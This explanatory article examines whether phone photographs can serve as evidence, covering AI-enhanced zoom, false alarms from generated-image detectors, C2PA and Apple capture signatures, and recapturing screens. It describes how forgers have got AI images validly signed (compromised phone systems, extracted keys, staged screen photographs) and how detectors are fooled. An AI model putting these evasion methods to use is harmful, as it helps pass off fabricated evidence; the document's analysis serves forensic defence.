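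"Faithful to the scene" is closest to what viewers care about, but nobody can check it from the file alone. A photograph can also fail this definition while meeting the others. If a court wants to know whether a driver could have seen a pedestrian, a night shot that makes a dark road look well lit is misleading, even if every pixel comes from a measurement. The portrait is less of a problem. Its blur might hide a clock on the wall, but a large lens would have hidden it too, and nothing false appears in its place.

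Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, suggest testing instead whether somebody altered the picture with harmful intent, but they admit that they can't say how to apply this test. It also misses the case of the number plate, since nobody intends a zoom network to turn an 8 into a 6, but the wrong car's owner may still get the fine.

When a photograph is used as evidence, it makes more sense to test whether the disputed detail is "faithful to the sensor data" than to test the whole picture. The portrait can then show who was sitting at the table, and the zoomed picture can show that a sign stood by the road, but not what was written on it. Editors on the German programme c't uplink were stricter. Sabah's *Çektiğiniz fotoğraflar aslında 'yalan' olabilir! Akıllı telefonlarda ortaya çıkan yapay zeka skandalı* (2026) reports their view that a picture stops being a photograph as soon as AI makes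 something up, such as false letters on street signs. An examiner who needs the letters should ask whether the phone kept the picture from before the enhancement. The Tom's Guide reviewer had such a version of a 100x shot, which was soft and out of focus but accurately recorded what the phone had captured.

### False alarms on phone photographs

Many detectors of generated images respond to marks that neural networks leave in fine detail. If phones use similar networks, these detectors may flag genuine photographs. Keuper and Keuper tried six detectors on a few dozen raw pictures from an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. Two detectors that had accepted 88% and 100% of older iPhone pictures from the web as real rejected every 15 Pro picture, while another accepted them all.

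They also photographed the same scenes in good and poor light, because phones process dark pictures more heavily. In poor light, one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, two detectors did better, and three did not change. They present the drop as evidence for their concern, but with so few pictures, the experiment doesn't show that the processing caused the errors. Raw files also differ from the JPEGs that such detectors learn from, whether or not the phone uses a neural network.

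Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran a much larger test. They collected 935,399 phone photographs from a public index of web images and ran 12 detectors on a sample of 9,115 (738 for one slow detector). Eleven were published methods, and the twelfth was their own variant of one of these. They set each detector's cut-off so that the share of real pictures it wrongly flagged equalled the share of generated pictures it missed. They did this once with images from an older type of generator and once with a 2026 collection of images from modern generators. The table shows five of the 12 detectors.

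| Detector | Phone photographs flagged, cut-off from older generators | Phone photographs flagged, cut-off from modern generators |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-Raising-the-Bar | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17.4% |

With the modern cut-off, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs as generated. The older cut-off looks safer only because it misses modern fakes, and with it UnivFD caught practically none of them. Even when von Stryk and Keuper let each detector flag 5% of the real pictures in the modern collection, none caught more than 13.5% of the generated ones, so a flag made the odds that a picture was generated at most 2.7 times as high.

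Phone processing doesn't seem to explain these false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper compared phones that process pictures heavily with phones that use no neural networks. Two detectors produced more false alarms on the heavily processed pictures, four produced fewer, and six showed no clear difference. They suggest that newer phones remove noise that leads some detectors to label real pictures as generated. But their heavily processed pictures came from phones released between 2018 and 2020. Only 212 pictures in the whole collection came from phones known to date from 2021 or later, so nobody has yet measured false alarms at this scale on phones with generative zoom.

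Such phones could also confuse tests for pasted objects. Google doesn't apply its zoom model to people, so a genuine 100x picture of a person in a field may show a conventionally processed person against a generated field. A program that looks for regions with different processing could mistake the person for a pasted object. Software shared by many phones has already caused false matches between sensor fingerprints.

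As a hypothetical example, if 98% of generated pictures and 2% of photographs carry the marks of a neural network, finding those marks multiplies the odds that a picture was generated by 49. If phones add the same marks, so that 40% of photographs carry them, the factor falls to about 2.5. Not finding the marks still multiplies the odds that the picture is a photograph by 30 (0.60/0.02), at least until forgers learn to remove them.

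Detectors would be more useful if they looked for marks that generators leave and phones don't. Bergmann and colleagues found a distinguishing mark for photographs saved in the JPEG AI format, which many detectors mistake for generated pictures. JPEG AI rounds a compact numerical version of the picture before storing it, which generators don't need to do, so traces of rounding help to tell the two apart. Finding a similar mark for phones would require pairs of raw and processed pictures from current phones, which von Stryk and Keuper plan to collect. Until then, an examiner with access to the claimed phone model can take test pictures in the same mode, with the same software version, and count how many the detector flags as generated.

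## Signing an image at the moment of capture

When a detector wrongly flags a phone photograph as generated, the photographer can do little to disprove it. A capture signature is another kind of evidence, which the camera creates before any dispute arises and a program can check without judging whether the image looks real. Many cameras and phones that sign pictures follow the C2PA standard, but Apple introduced its own system in September 2026. Attackers have got false pictures past several signing systems without breaking the cryptography.

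### How a Pixel phone signs a photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phones add a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph that their camera app takes. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes a process that begins before anyone presses the shutter. A security chip generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, so the camera app can send data to the chip for signing but can't read the key. The phone sends the public key to a certification authority run by Google, along with evidence from the hardware, called attestation. This evidence shows that the phone is genuine, that it started with approved software, how recent its security updates are, and that the request came from the real camera app. If the evidence is in order, the authority issues a certificate, a short file that links the public key to the camera app and contains the authority's signature.

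Once the phone has taken and processed the picture, the app computes a hash of the file. The signed record is stored in the same file, so the hash has to skip the record's bytes. Otherwise, adding the signature would change the hash. The standard also lets an app leave out other bytes, such as the location, so that the photographer can delete them later without invalidating the signature.

The record contains the hash and statements about the picture, for example that a camera captured it and which app made the record. The security chip signs the hash and statements together, so changing a statement invalidates the signature, as does changing any pixel the hash covers.

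Certificates expire, so the phone also needs proof that it made the signature while the certificate was valid. A timestamp, which is a signed statement that the signature existed at a certain time, provides that proof. A server usually supplies the timestamp, but the Pixel 10 can make its own offline, using a clock that the owner can't set and that keeps running as long as the phone has power.

A program called a validator checks such a file's hash and signature, then follows the chain of certificates. An authority signs the phone's certificate, a higher authority may sign that authority's certificate, and the chain has to end at an authority on the validator's list of trusted authorities. Web browsers check websites in much the same way. The validator should also check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires.

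If the owner later edits the picture in Google Photos, the program adds another signed record. The file then holds a history of the picture, and each step in it is reliable only if the software recorded that step accurately.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows that somebody signed this picture's hash with a key certified for the Pixel camera app, and that the covered bytes haven't changed since. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, call this kind of information provenance, the history of a file. C2PA was not designed to establish authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents events.

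Some services label signed images "Captured with a camera". A valid signature justifies that label only if only the camera app could use the key and the app signed nothing but what the sensor recorded. Both conditions depend on the phone's hardware and operating system. Even then, the label doesn't show that the pictured event happened, because the camera could have been pointed at a screen. Sony's signing cameras also record depth for this reason.

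A signature covers whatever the phone produced, including any letters that a zoom network invented. C2PA prescribes a description for each capture mode, so the record can show that the phone used AI, but the signature is equally valid either way.

Lynch and Hanna explain that Google doesn't simply label pictures as "AI" or "not AI" because, if only synthetic pictures have labels, people wrongly conclude that the rest are real. Researchers call this mistake the implied truth effect. Google instead divides pictures into those that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and those that don't. People can also read too much into this proof. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what it delivers.

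Signing stops casual forgers. A reporter for Android Authority tried to pass off an AI-edited picture from a Pixel 10 as one straight out of the camera, and to make a real picture look edited. All the basic attempts failed.

### The gap between the sensor and the signer

Signing software signs whatever data it receives. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), which proposes a more secure camera design, calls the result "garbage in, gospel out". In a phone, the pixel values travel from the sensor over an internal connection to the processor, pass through the image pipeline and reach the camera app, which has them signed. That connection usually has no encryption or proof of where the data came from. If someone feeds other pixels into it, the processor treats them as the sensor's own, and the fake image receives a valid signature.

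A camera can sign at several points along this path, and a forger has less room to interfere if it signs early.

| Place of signing | What the signer receives | What a forger has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Camera app, with a key in a security chip | The finished picture | The operating system, the app or the sensor connection |
| Isolated area of the main processor | Data from the sensor connection, which it processes itself | The isolated area, or the connection if nothing protects it |
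| The sensor | Its own measurements | The sensor |

Jang's design signs the image in the isolated area and protects the connection between the sensor and the processor. The two first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame and attaches a code that depends on a shared secret and on every bit of the frame, so any change in transit makes the code wrong. Each frame also has a number, and the processor rejects numbers it has seen before, which prevents someone from recording genuine frames and feeding them into the camera later. The isolated area converts the frame to a JPEG, signs it and releases it as a C2PA file, so the operating system never handles an unsigned version.

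Car makers have a similar problem, because software that steers a car must be able to rely on its cameras. A MIPI Alliance standard already protects camera data inside a vehicle, but only as far as the processor, and it gives outsiders no way to verify the data. Jang therefore adds the C2PA signature at the end.

### Stolen keys and borrowed cameras

Canon and Nikon sold systems for verifying photographs well before C2PA. In 2010 and 2011, ElcomSoft, a company that makes password-recovery software, showed that it could defeat both. According to Jang, ElcomSoft extracted the secret signing keys from the cameras' firmware, the software built into them, which compromised the systems as a whole. Anyone with a copy of a key can use it to sign any picture on any computer, and a verification program can't distinguish the result from a genuine photograph.

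Security chips are meant to prevent theft of the private key by never letting it leave the chip. But a forger can still get the camera itself to sign a fake image. Golaszewski and colleagues recount how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon responded in November 2025 by revoking the camera's certificate.

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, the security researcher Buchanan (2026) took control of an Android phone's operating system and had the phone's security chip sign an AI-generated image on behalf of the Pixel camera app. A public validator then identified the image as an unedited photograph from that app. A generated video on YouTube also received the label "captured with a camera". The chip protected the signing key throughout, but it accepts requests from the operating system and has no way to check whether they really come from a camera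 app.

Google issues certificates only to phones that pass its attestation checks, but a phone can still pass after an attacker exploits a flaw in its running system. The checks cover the software that the phone started with and its latest security update. The exploit changes neither, so Google's servers keep supplying certificates.

Buchanan chose the Pixel because its camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines, which only Android apps could reach at the time of Google's announcement. The attack therefore can't be blamed on one careless manufacturer. Buchanan also argues that nobody can realistically fix the weakness, because new software flaws turn up faster than updates, governments and forensic companies keep private stocks of unpublished flaws, and some flaws are in the hardware of phones that people already own. However, an early version of the attack worked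 on a cheap Samsung phone only until a security update turned on an extra protection, so manufacturers can evidently make such attacks harder.

Buchanan had reported the problems to the companies at least 90 days before publishing. On the day the article appeared, the label vanished from the YouTube video. Buchanan presumed that Google had removed it by hand, and posted another forged example in the video's place. Lynch and Hanna, writing for Google in 2025, had already written that the security of any C2PA record depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which in turn depends on up-to-date security patches. People who see the label "captured with a camera" under a video aren't told about that condition.

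The mathematics worked as intended in all these cases. To break it, a forger would have to produce a false picture with the same hash as a signed one, or calculate the private key from the public one. With SHA-256 and a computer that tries a billion billion files a second, finding a file with a given hash would take more than 10⁵¹ years on average. A forger who copies the key or controls the device that holds it doesn't need to do either, because he can put a genuine signature on a false picture.

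A copied signing key works on any computer, and if many cameras share it, the maker can't revoke it without also invalidating the genuine pictures from all of them. Somebody who controls a single phone can sign only through that phone, but can do it for other people. A forger could send the phone's owner a picture and receive it back signed.

A service that puts valid capture signatures on fakes can greatly weaken the signature as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of genuine news pictures and 1 in 10,000 fakes have a valid signature. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 2,000. If the service raised the proportion of fakes with a valid signature to 1 in 100, that factor would fall to 20.

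### Weak checks on C2PA files

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined how well C2PA limits the damage when something goes wrong. They published the results in April 2026 as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. C2PA itself promises that validators can detect changes to the signed record and to the covered part of the file. The researchers added three requirements that they consider essential:

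- The camera and the validator should agree on the time of signing.
- Different validators should reach the same verdict.
- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 meet none of the five.

Revocation is the most serious gap. If an attacker obtains a key, the authority can revoke its certificate, but this protects only viewers whose validator checks for revocations, and C2PA makes that check optional. When the researchers opened the Nikon image that Horshack had signed, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid although Nikon had revoked the certificate. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

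To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The only method it allows is to ask the certificate authority about one certificate at a time. Google gives each photograph its own certificate, so asking about a certificate would tell the authority which photograph somebody was looking at. The authority could instead publish a list of all revoked certificates, which a validator would download and search itself, so nobody else would learn which photograph was being checked. C2PA forbids such lists, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that they protect privacy better than individual queries.

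They also found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data does not refer to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore remove it and attach another, and validators display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp service certifies only the current time, so a replacement from such a service could make last year's photograph look like today's, but could not make a photograph look older than it is. The researchers recommend putting evidence of the time inside the signed data.

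A similar problem arises because an app may leave some bytes out of the hash. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location, and when Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its photographs, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They suggest signing everything and adding another signature whenever someone removes data for privacy.

A file can also fail validation without being changed. A picture from a trial of C2PA by Arizona's Secretary of State, for example, validated in January 2025 but not a year later. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates and note that federal law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. C2PA's conformance programme did not catch these problems. It relies largely on companies' own reports, sets no security requirements for validators, and doesn't examine a product's source code or how it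 works.

The verdict that C2PA meets none of its goals is harsher than some of this evidence supports. An attacker needs a compromised key or camera to make a fake pass because of unchecked revocations. Without one, changing a pixel still breaks the signature, as the Android Authority reporter found. Changing the timestamp or location requires only the file, not a key. The pixels of a signed photograph are therefore more trustworthy than the date and place shown with it.

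Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple's system signs pixels in the sensor and does not rely on the phone's operating system to prove they are authentic. It is an optional mode that works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) explains why signing only the finished picture or only the raw sensor values is not enough. If the camera signs the finished picture, an attacker can replace the pixels on their way from the sensor or alter them in the operating system. If the sensor signs its raw values, they are safe from that moment, but processing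 them into a viewable picture changes the data, so the signature no longer matches.

Apple therefore has the sensor sign the raw data, producing a file it calls a secure digital negative. A cloud service later turns this file into an ordinary picture and signs the picture too.

Gregory, who leads the human-rights organisation WITNESS and was briefed by Apple, says the sensor generates its own key when the factory first starts it up. It never releases the private half, and Apple certifies only the public half. When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't modify the pixel data, and it signs the data immediately after capture. Someone who has taken over the operating system can still replace the data afterwards but can't get the replacement signed. This protection matters for iPhones as well as Android phones. MacRumors' *iPhone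 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* appeared on a page that also listed a report that another new model, the iPhone Duo, had been jailbroken (had its software restrictions removed) on its launch day.

A few facts about the picture, such as the focal length and the edges of a digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside the phone, signs these facts separately, and they can't alter the pixels. Apple can use a factory record to check that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone.

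#### Bounds on the time of capture

A C2PA timestamp from a server shows only that a signature existed by a certain time. It gives the latest possible time of capture, so it alone can't expose an old photograph passed off as new. Apple's method also establishes the earliest possible time. About every 15 minutes on average, the phone obtains a signed time token from Apple and keeps the most recent one, which the sensor signs together with the pixels. The picture must be newer than the token, because nobody can have a token before Apple issues it. After the capture, the phone obtains another token, which shows that the picture existed by then.

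If the phone received a token at 14:00, took the picture at 14:09 and got the next token at 14:10, the photographer can prove that the picture was taken within those ten minutes. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) notes that an offline phone can add the later token afterwards. A hiker who loses the signal at 9:00 and gets it back at 19:00 can therefore prove only that the picture was taken during those ten hours. The Pixel's offline timestamp is more exact, but the viewer has to trust a clock inside the phone.

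#### Developing the negative

The negative stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it. The phone then uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple says it processes personal data without being able to see it. The service checks the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave, confirms that the two belong together, and verifies that approved software is handling the image. It then performs the demosaicing, tone mapping and compression that the sensor skipped and produces a JPEG. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that outside experts can examine this software and confirm that it doesn't alter the picture.

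The service signs the JPEG with both RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, according to TechSpot. ML-DSA-87 is designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA-3072. A forger would have to defeat both. The owner gets the normal photograph, which may have had a passer-by erased, and a reference image that still includes them.

All reference images have Apple's signature, not the sensor's, so an outsider can't tell from the signatures whether the same phone took two of them. Google's Pixel phones also prevent signatures from revealing this, by using each key and certificate for only one picture. If a Pixel signed every picture with the same key, someone could match a whistle-blower's anonymous photograph to holiday pictures posted under that person's real name.

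#### Revocation without naming the photographer

Hiding which pictures came from the same phone makes it harder to deal with a compromised one. According to Lynch and Hanna, not even Google can tell which pictures came from the same Pixel. If so, Google can't find and revoke every picture a compromised Pixel has signed, only the fakes that somebody reports. Apple accepted a little less privacy so that it could revoke pictures more effectively. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026), Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor each reference image came from but never has access to the images. Apple can use the record to revoke a single picture or everything from one sensor.

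Viewers' devices store lists of revoked pictures and search them locally, so nobody learns which picture a person is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues recommended a similar remedy for C2PA.

### Apple against C2PA, and the objections to Apple

Apple criticises C2PA for attaching its records after capture. It argues that a compromise at any point in the chain of edits can then falsify the result without the viewer noticing, and that the record can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular device or person. Buchanan's forged image supports the first criticism. Whether the second applies depends on who implements the standard. It applies to a camera that signs every picture with the same key, or a news photographer who signs with a personal certificate, but not to the Pixel, which uses each key only once.

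C2PA does not require a camera to sign late. Jang's design makes a C2PA file from data that the sensor has already protected, and Google says it is working with C2PA on future security ratings that push protection deeper into the hardware. The weakness Apple describes is therefore more a problem with existing C2PA phones than with the format. A C2PA history also lets a news agency show how it cropped and brightened a picture before publication, which Apple's system does not do. Apple instead offers the unedited version for comparison, and viewers have to spot the differences.

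Apple's approach also concentrates trust in one company. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that Apple, after receiving the upload, simply vouches for the picture in place of the photographer. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that the feature might not work with other companies' systems. Apple has since opened interfaces that let other apps on its own platforms display reference images, and Gregory reports a promise of third-party viewers. Availability also depends on regulators. MacRumors reported that the feature would not launch in China, and that users in the EU could develop and view reference images at launch but not capture them.

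The privacy promise has conditions. Apple warns, in a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, that sharing a negative before developing it can reveal the phone's serial number and the whole frame, including parts cut off by the zoom. 9to5Mac found that a test version of the software sends some sensor information and metadata to Apple, but not the photograph itself. Schneier writes in his summary that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A reader pointed out that this contradicts Apple's description, which says outsiders cannot do so.

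The sensor's PRNU pattern may also link the pictures, because it is in the raw data and partly survives demosaicing and compression. Unless Apple's cloud service suppresses the pattern, an examiner with several reference images could test whether one sensor took the pictures, even without the phone. Shared processing on phones of the same model would make the test less reliable, and nobody seems to have tried it on these files. An unlinkable signature may therefore not be enough to protect a photographer in danger.

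Gregory notes that after development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. The negative contains the sensor's signature, while the JPEG has only Apple's statement that the signature was valid. Someone who expects a legal dispute should keep the negative so that a court's expert can examine the raw data, but should share it only with people who are allowed to know which phone took it.

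Revocation can also hurt honest photographers. One of Schneier's readers imagined somebody compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. If the phone had taken 400 genuine reference images and the attacker added three false ones, revoking the whole sensor would discredit all 403. Apple could revoke only the fakes, but it would have to know which they were. The time bounds could help, because any picture whose later token predates the attack must be genuine. But Apple would need to know when the attack happened, and viewers would have to trust its decision.

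Some revocations will also rest on a statistical judgement. Apple uses an AI model, whose workings it keeps secret, to score whether each picture's sensor data match what its hardware should produce. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also questioned whether the feature suits identity checks and pointed out that its anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. They raised the possibility of photographing a screen, since the sensor would sign that picture like any other. Gregory notes that Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether the secret check tests for this.

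## Photographs of screens: a real camera and a false scene

Apple's sensor signs whatever it records, including a picture on a television. Someone who wants a signed fake can show a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, a technique examiners call recapture. The lens then adds real fringes and blur, the sensor adds its own fingerprint, and the camera adds a valid signature. An examiner would correctly conclude that a camera recorded the file, even though the scene never existed. Succinct, a company that makes signing software for phone apps, describes such a picture as cryptographically valid but visually misleading.

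Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, give the example of a forger who digitally removes a wallet from a photograph, shows the result on a television and photographs the screen. This takes more work than a digital fake, because somebody has to set up a screen and a camera for each picture, but it requires no stolen key or hacked phone. In the past, people used this technique, called recapture, mainly to fool face-recognition systems, first with printed photographs and later with screens. A forger who wanted to fool human viewers could just post the fake, but capture signatures now give forgers a reason to photograph it first.

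### What changes when the subject is a screen

Everything on a screen is at about the same distance from the lens, and two cameras side by side can detect this. Suppose a phone has two cameras 1 centimetre apart, each with a focal length of 3,000 pixels. Between the two views, a face 1 metre away shifts by 3,000 × 0.01/1 = 30 pixels and a house 10 metres away shifts by 3 pixels. If the face and the house are both on a television 1 metre away, both shift by 30 pixels. A single picture doesn't contain these shifts, so the phone has to record them when it takes the photograph.

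Moiré patterns appear where two fine grids overlap. A sensor with the usual filter layout measures red at every second pixel along a row. If the screen's pixels land 2.1 sensor pixels apart, 20 screen pixels cover the same 42 sensor pixels as 21 red measurements. Over those 42 pixels, the measurements shift gradually from the bright part of a screen pixel to the dark gap and back, which leaves a stripe every 42 pixels. The green and blue stripes fall elsewhere, so the bands look coloured. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width removes the screen's own grid but leaves stripes about 10 pixels apart. If the lens blurs the grid before it reaches the sensor, there may be no stripes.

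A screen is also much dimmer than a sunlit scene. White paper in full sun has a luminance of about 30,000 candelas per square metre, while a bright television reaches perhaps 1,000. At f/1.8 and ISO 100, a phone would expose for about 1/8,000 of a second in a sunny street and about 1/260 of a second in front of the television. If the signed data for a photograph of a sunny scene show the longer exposure, the examiner has good reason to suspect a screen. The check doesn't help with pictures of ordinary rooms, which a television can show at their real brightness.

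Screens leave other marks. They mix every colour from three, so they can't reproduce the most saturated ones. Room light reflects off the glass, turning black areas grey and sometimes showing the photographer. Many screens control their brightness by switching on and off rapidly. If a screen does this 240 times a second and the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read out its rows, a short exposure will contain about five dark bands.

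The recapture adds a second round of lens effects to any that the displayed picture already has. One might expect two sets of coloured fringes to be conspicuous, but they merge. If one lens enlarged the red image by a small fraction ε₁ about the centre c₁, and the other by ε₂ about c₂, a point at x shifts by about

ε₁(x − c₁) + ε₂(x − c₂) = (ε₁ + ε₂)(x − c)

where c is the average of the two centres, weighted by ε₁ and ε₂. Johnson and Farid's fringe test would therefore find a single lens whose centre lies between the two, as in a slightly cropped photograph. A generated picture with no fringes of its own would simply acquire those of the real lens.

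Errors in a scene's geometry remain when the picture is photographed again. Apart from lens distortion, a photograph of a flat picture taken from any angle keeps straight lines straight, and lines that meet at one point still meet. If the shadows in a generated picture don't lead back to one lamp, they won't in a photograph of it either.

### How well people and programs recognise recaptures

Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults at their university eight original photographs and eight recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. The participants knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, but they were right only 50.15% of the time, no better than chance. They recognised 44% of the recaptures and, judging from their overall score, mistook about 44% of the originals for recaptures. The participants viewed the pictures on a 14-inch laptop screen, so an examiner who enlarges the files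 might do better.

Programs do much better on recaptures that nobody has tried to disguise. *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (2024) cites a 2008 method that analysed how highlights are distributed, and later ones based on texture, noise and the sharpness of edges. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) presents a neural network for phones, intended to stop people forwarding photographs of screens. The network wrongly flagged 4 of 225 originals and missed 2 of 225 recaptures, so it was about 56 times as likely to flag a recapture as an original. The false alarms were mostly pictures with extreme motion blur, heavy compression or a pane of glass in front of the subject. Both missed recaptures were of high-end OLED screens in favourable light. The researchers photographed the screens from 20 to 50 centimetres away at angles of 15 to 45 degrees, so the result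 may not apply to a large television across a room.

A detector that works on one set of screens may not work on others. Liu and colleagues point out that most detectors of this kind need training on the exact model of display panel, and new panels appear constantly. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides a test set for this problem, with 497 genuine photographs of shop receipts and 804 recaptures made with three phones and two laptops. Receipts resemble identity documents but raise fewer privacy problems. The researchers also recorded whether a hand was visible, because a detector could otherwise learn to look for hands instead of screens.

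A forger who prepares carefully can defeat many of these programs. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier detector that was right more than 95% of the time, and up to 99% for larger pictures. They adapted fake pictures to a particular camera and monitor, without inside knowledge of the detectors. This reduced the accuracy of leading recapture detectors and generated-image detectors by more than 50%, even though the recapture detectors had also been trained on pictures from the same camera and monitor.

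The signature does restrict the forger, because any later retouching would invalidate it. The forger can no longer restore a demosaicing pattern or copy a noiseprint onto the finished file, although using a real camera makes both unnecessary. All the forger's work has to happen before the shutter opens, and Park and colleagues showed that this can be enough.

Recapture also hides the marks that many detectors of generated images rely on. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested such detectors on generated pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. Two specialised detectors, SAFE and NPR, caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. A simple classifier built on MetaCLIP 2, a large general-purpose image model, was still right about 72% of the time. If its errors fall equally on real and generated pictures, a verdict of "generated" multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 2.6. The researchers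 suggest that such models also respond to a picture's structure and content, which survive recapture better than fine detail does.

### Measuring depth when the camera signs

A camera can check for a screen by measuring distances. Liu and colleagues used the time-of-flight sensors in some phones, which measure how far away each point is by sending out light and detecting its return. A flat surface alone doesn't prove that the camera is facing a screen, since walls and floors are also flat, so their program, Scoop, compares the measured distances with those a neural network estimates from the picture.

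If the picture shows a bare wall, the sensor and the network both give a flat surface. If it shows a kitchen on a television, the sensor measures a flat surface while the network estimates a room several metres deep. Every network tested made this mistake when the television's frame was out of view, and Scoop depends on that mistake. The program compares the two depths region by region and marks mismatches in red. The viewer decides whether they matter, because somebody who photographs a sports match on television isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

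They tested the program on 78 recapture scenes and 44 ordinary ones, using televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures.

| Phone and depth map | Recaptures flagged | Ordinary scenes flagged | A flag favours "recapture" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro, full resolution | 94.8% | about 2% | about 40 |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced resolution | 90.9% | 17.8% | 5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.0% | 17.8% | 4 |

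Liu and colleagues give the first false-alarm rate as 0.02%, but a single false alarm among 44 scenes would be 2.3%. They probably meant the fraction 0.02, or 2%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 signed pictures are recaptures. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the iPhone version would flag 95 of them and about 200 ordinary pictures, so about a third of its flags would be right. At 0.02%, nearly all of them would be right. The Samsung version would flag 74 recaptures and about 1,760 ordinary pictures, so only 4% of its flags would be right.

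Sony sells a depth check with its signing cameras. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the company opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, after offering it only to news organisations. The camera records depth information when the photo is taken, and Sony issues a web report that can show that the subject was three-dimensional. Stout notes that the check isn't always conclusive. Photographers can also leave some items out of the report. If they can omit the depth result, a viewer who doesn't find it can't tell whether the camera detected a flat surface, the check was inconclusive or it wasn't run. Nobody seems to have published error rates for Sony's check, so it is unclear whether it performs more like Scoop on the iPhone or on the Samsung.

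Smaller companies combine several checks. *How We Built Multi-Modal Screen Detection for Cryptographic Evidence Capture* describes those in the capture app VeraSnap, which measures depth, looks for moiré and flicker, and uses the phone's motion sensors to check that a person was present.

### Apple's fraud analysis

Apple promises that a reference image is a real photograph, taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. A photograph of a television meets these conditions. The signed time bounds help only if the picture is presented as showing a dated event. If a photograph supposedly shows an explosion at noon, but the earliest time it could have been taken is 14:00, the camera didn't record the explosion itself. The bounds are less useful for a picture of two people in an office, which usually implies no particular time.

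Apple's second line of defence is the secret AI model that scores each picture's sensor data. According to Gregory, it also keeps a running score for each sensor. If one camera's pictures drift too far from what its sensor should physically produce, Apple can revoke all of them.

This seems designed mainly to catch invented sensor data. Somebody who extracted a sensor's key could sign any numbers, but would have to invent noise that grows correctly with brightness and a fixed pattern that stays the same from one picture to the next. A photograph of a screen has the right noise and pattern because a real sensor produced them, so a model that tests only for genuine sensor output should accept it.

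Apple may also have trained the model to recognise screens, as makers of specialised capture apps have done for some time, but its technical paper doesn't specify this. Apple would be well placed to do so because its cloud service receives the raw data, in which moiré should be easier to find than in a compressed JPEG. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible, since a published model would be easier to attack, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring the model's error rate. An outsider could photograph a few televisions and see whether Apple develops the negatives, but acceptance would prove little because the running score might still lead to revocation.

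### Solid props and staged scenes

Depth sensing doesn't work for subjects that are flat in reality. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish a contract on a desk from a doctored contract on a screen. In such cases, an examiner has to rely on moiré, reflections and exposure, or ask to see the physical document.

Depth sensors also have a limited range, about 8 metres for the phones in the Scoop tests. A forger needs a screen about 11 metres across to fill the frame of a typical wide phone lens from beyond that range. Liu and colleagues therefore think such attacks would cost too much, although a telephoto lens has a narrower field of view and would need a smaller screen.

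A forger can also put real objects in front of a screen, so that only part of the scene is false. A person photographed in front of a television showing a foreign city appears to be in that city. The sensor measures a real body and a flat background, and the program has to detect that the background should be deeper. On scenes that mixed real objects with screens or cutouts, the Samsung version caught less than half as many recaptures as the iPhone version.

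Solid props are harder still to detect. If somebody projects a face onto a life-size model of a head, the measured depth matches the apparent depth. Liu and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests. They haven't tested miniatures either, but they expect Scoop to catch them because the sensor measures real distances. The far end of a model street might be 1 metre from the camera but look 50 metres away in the picture.

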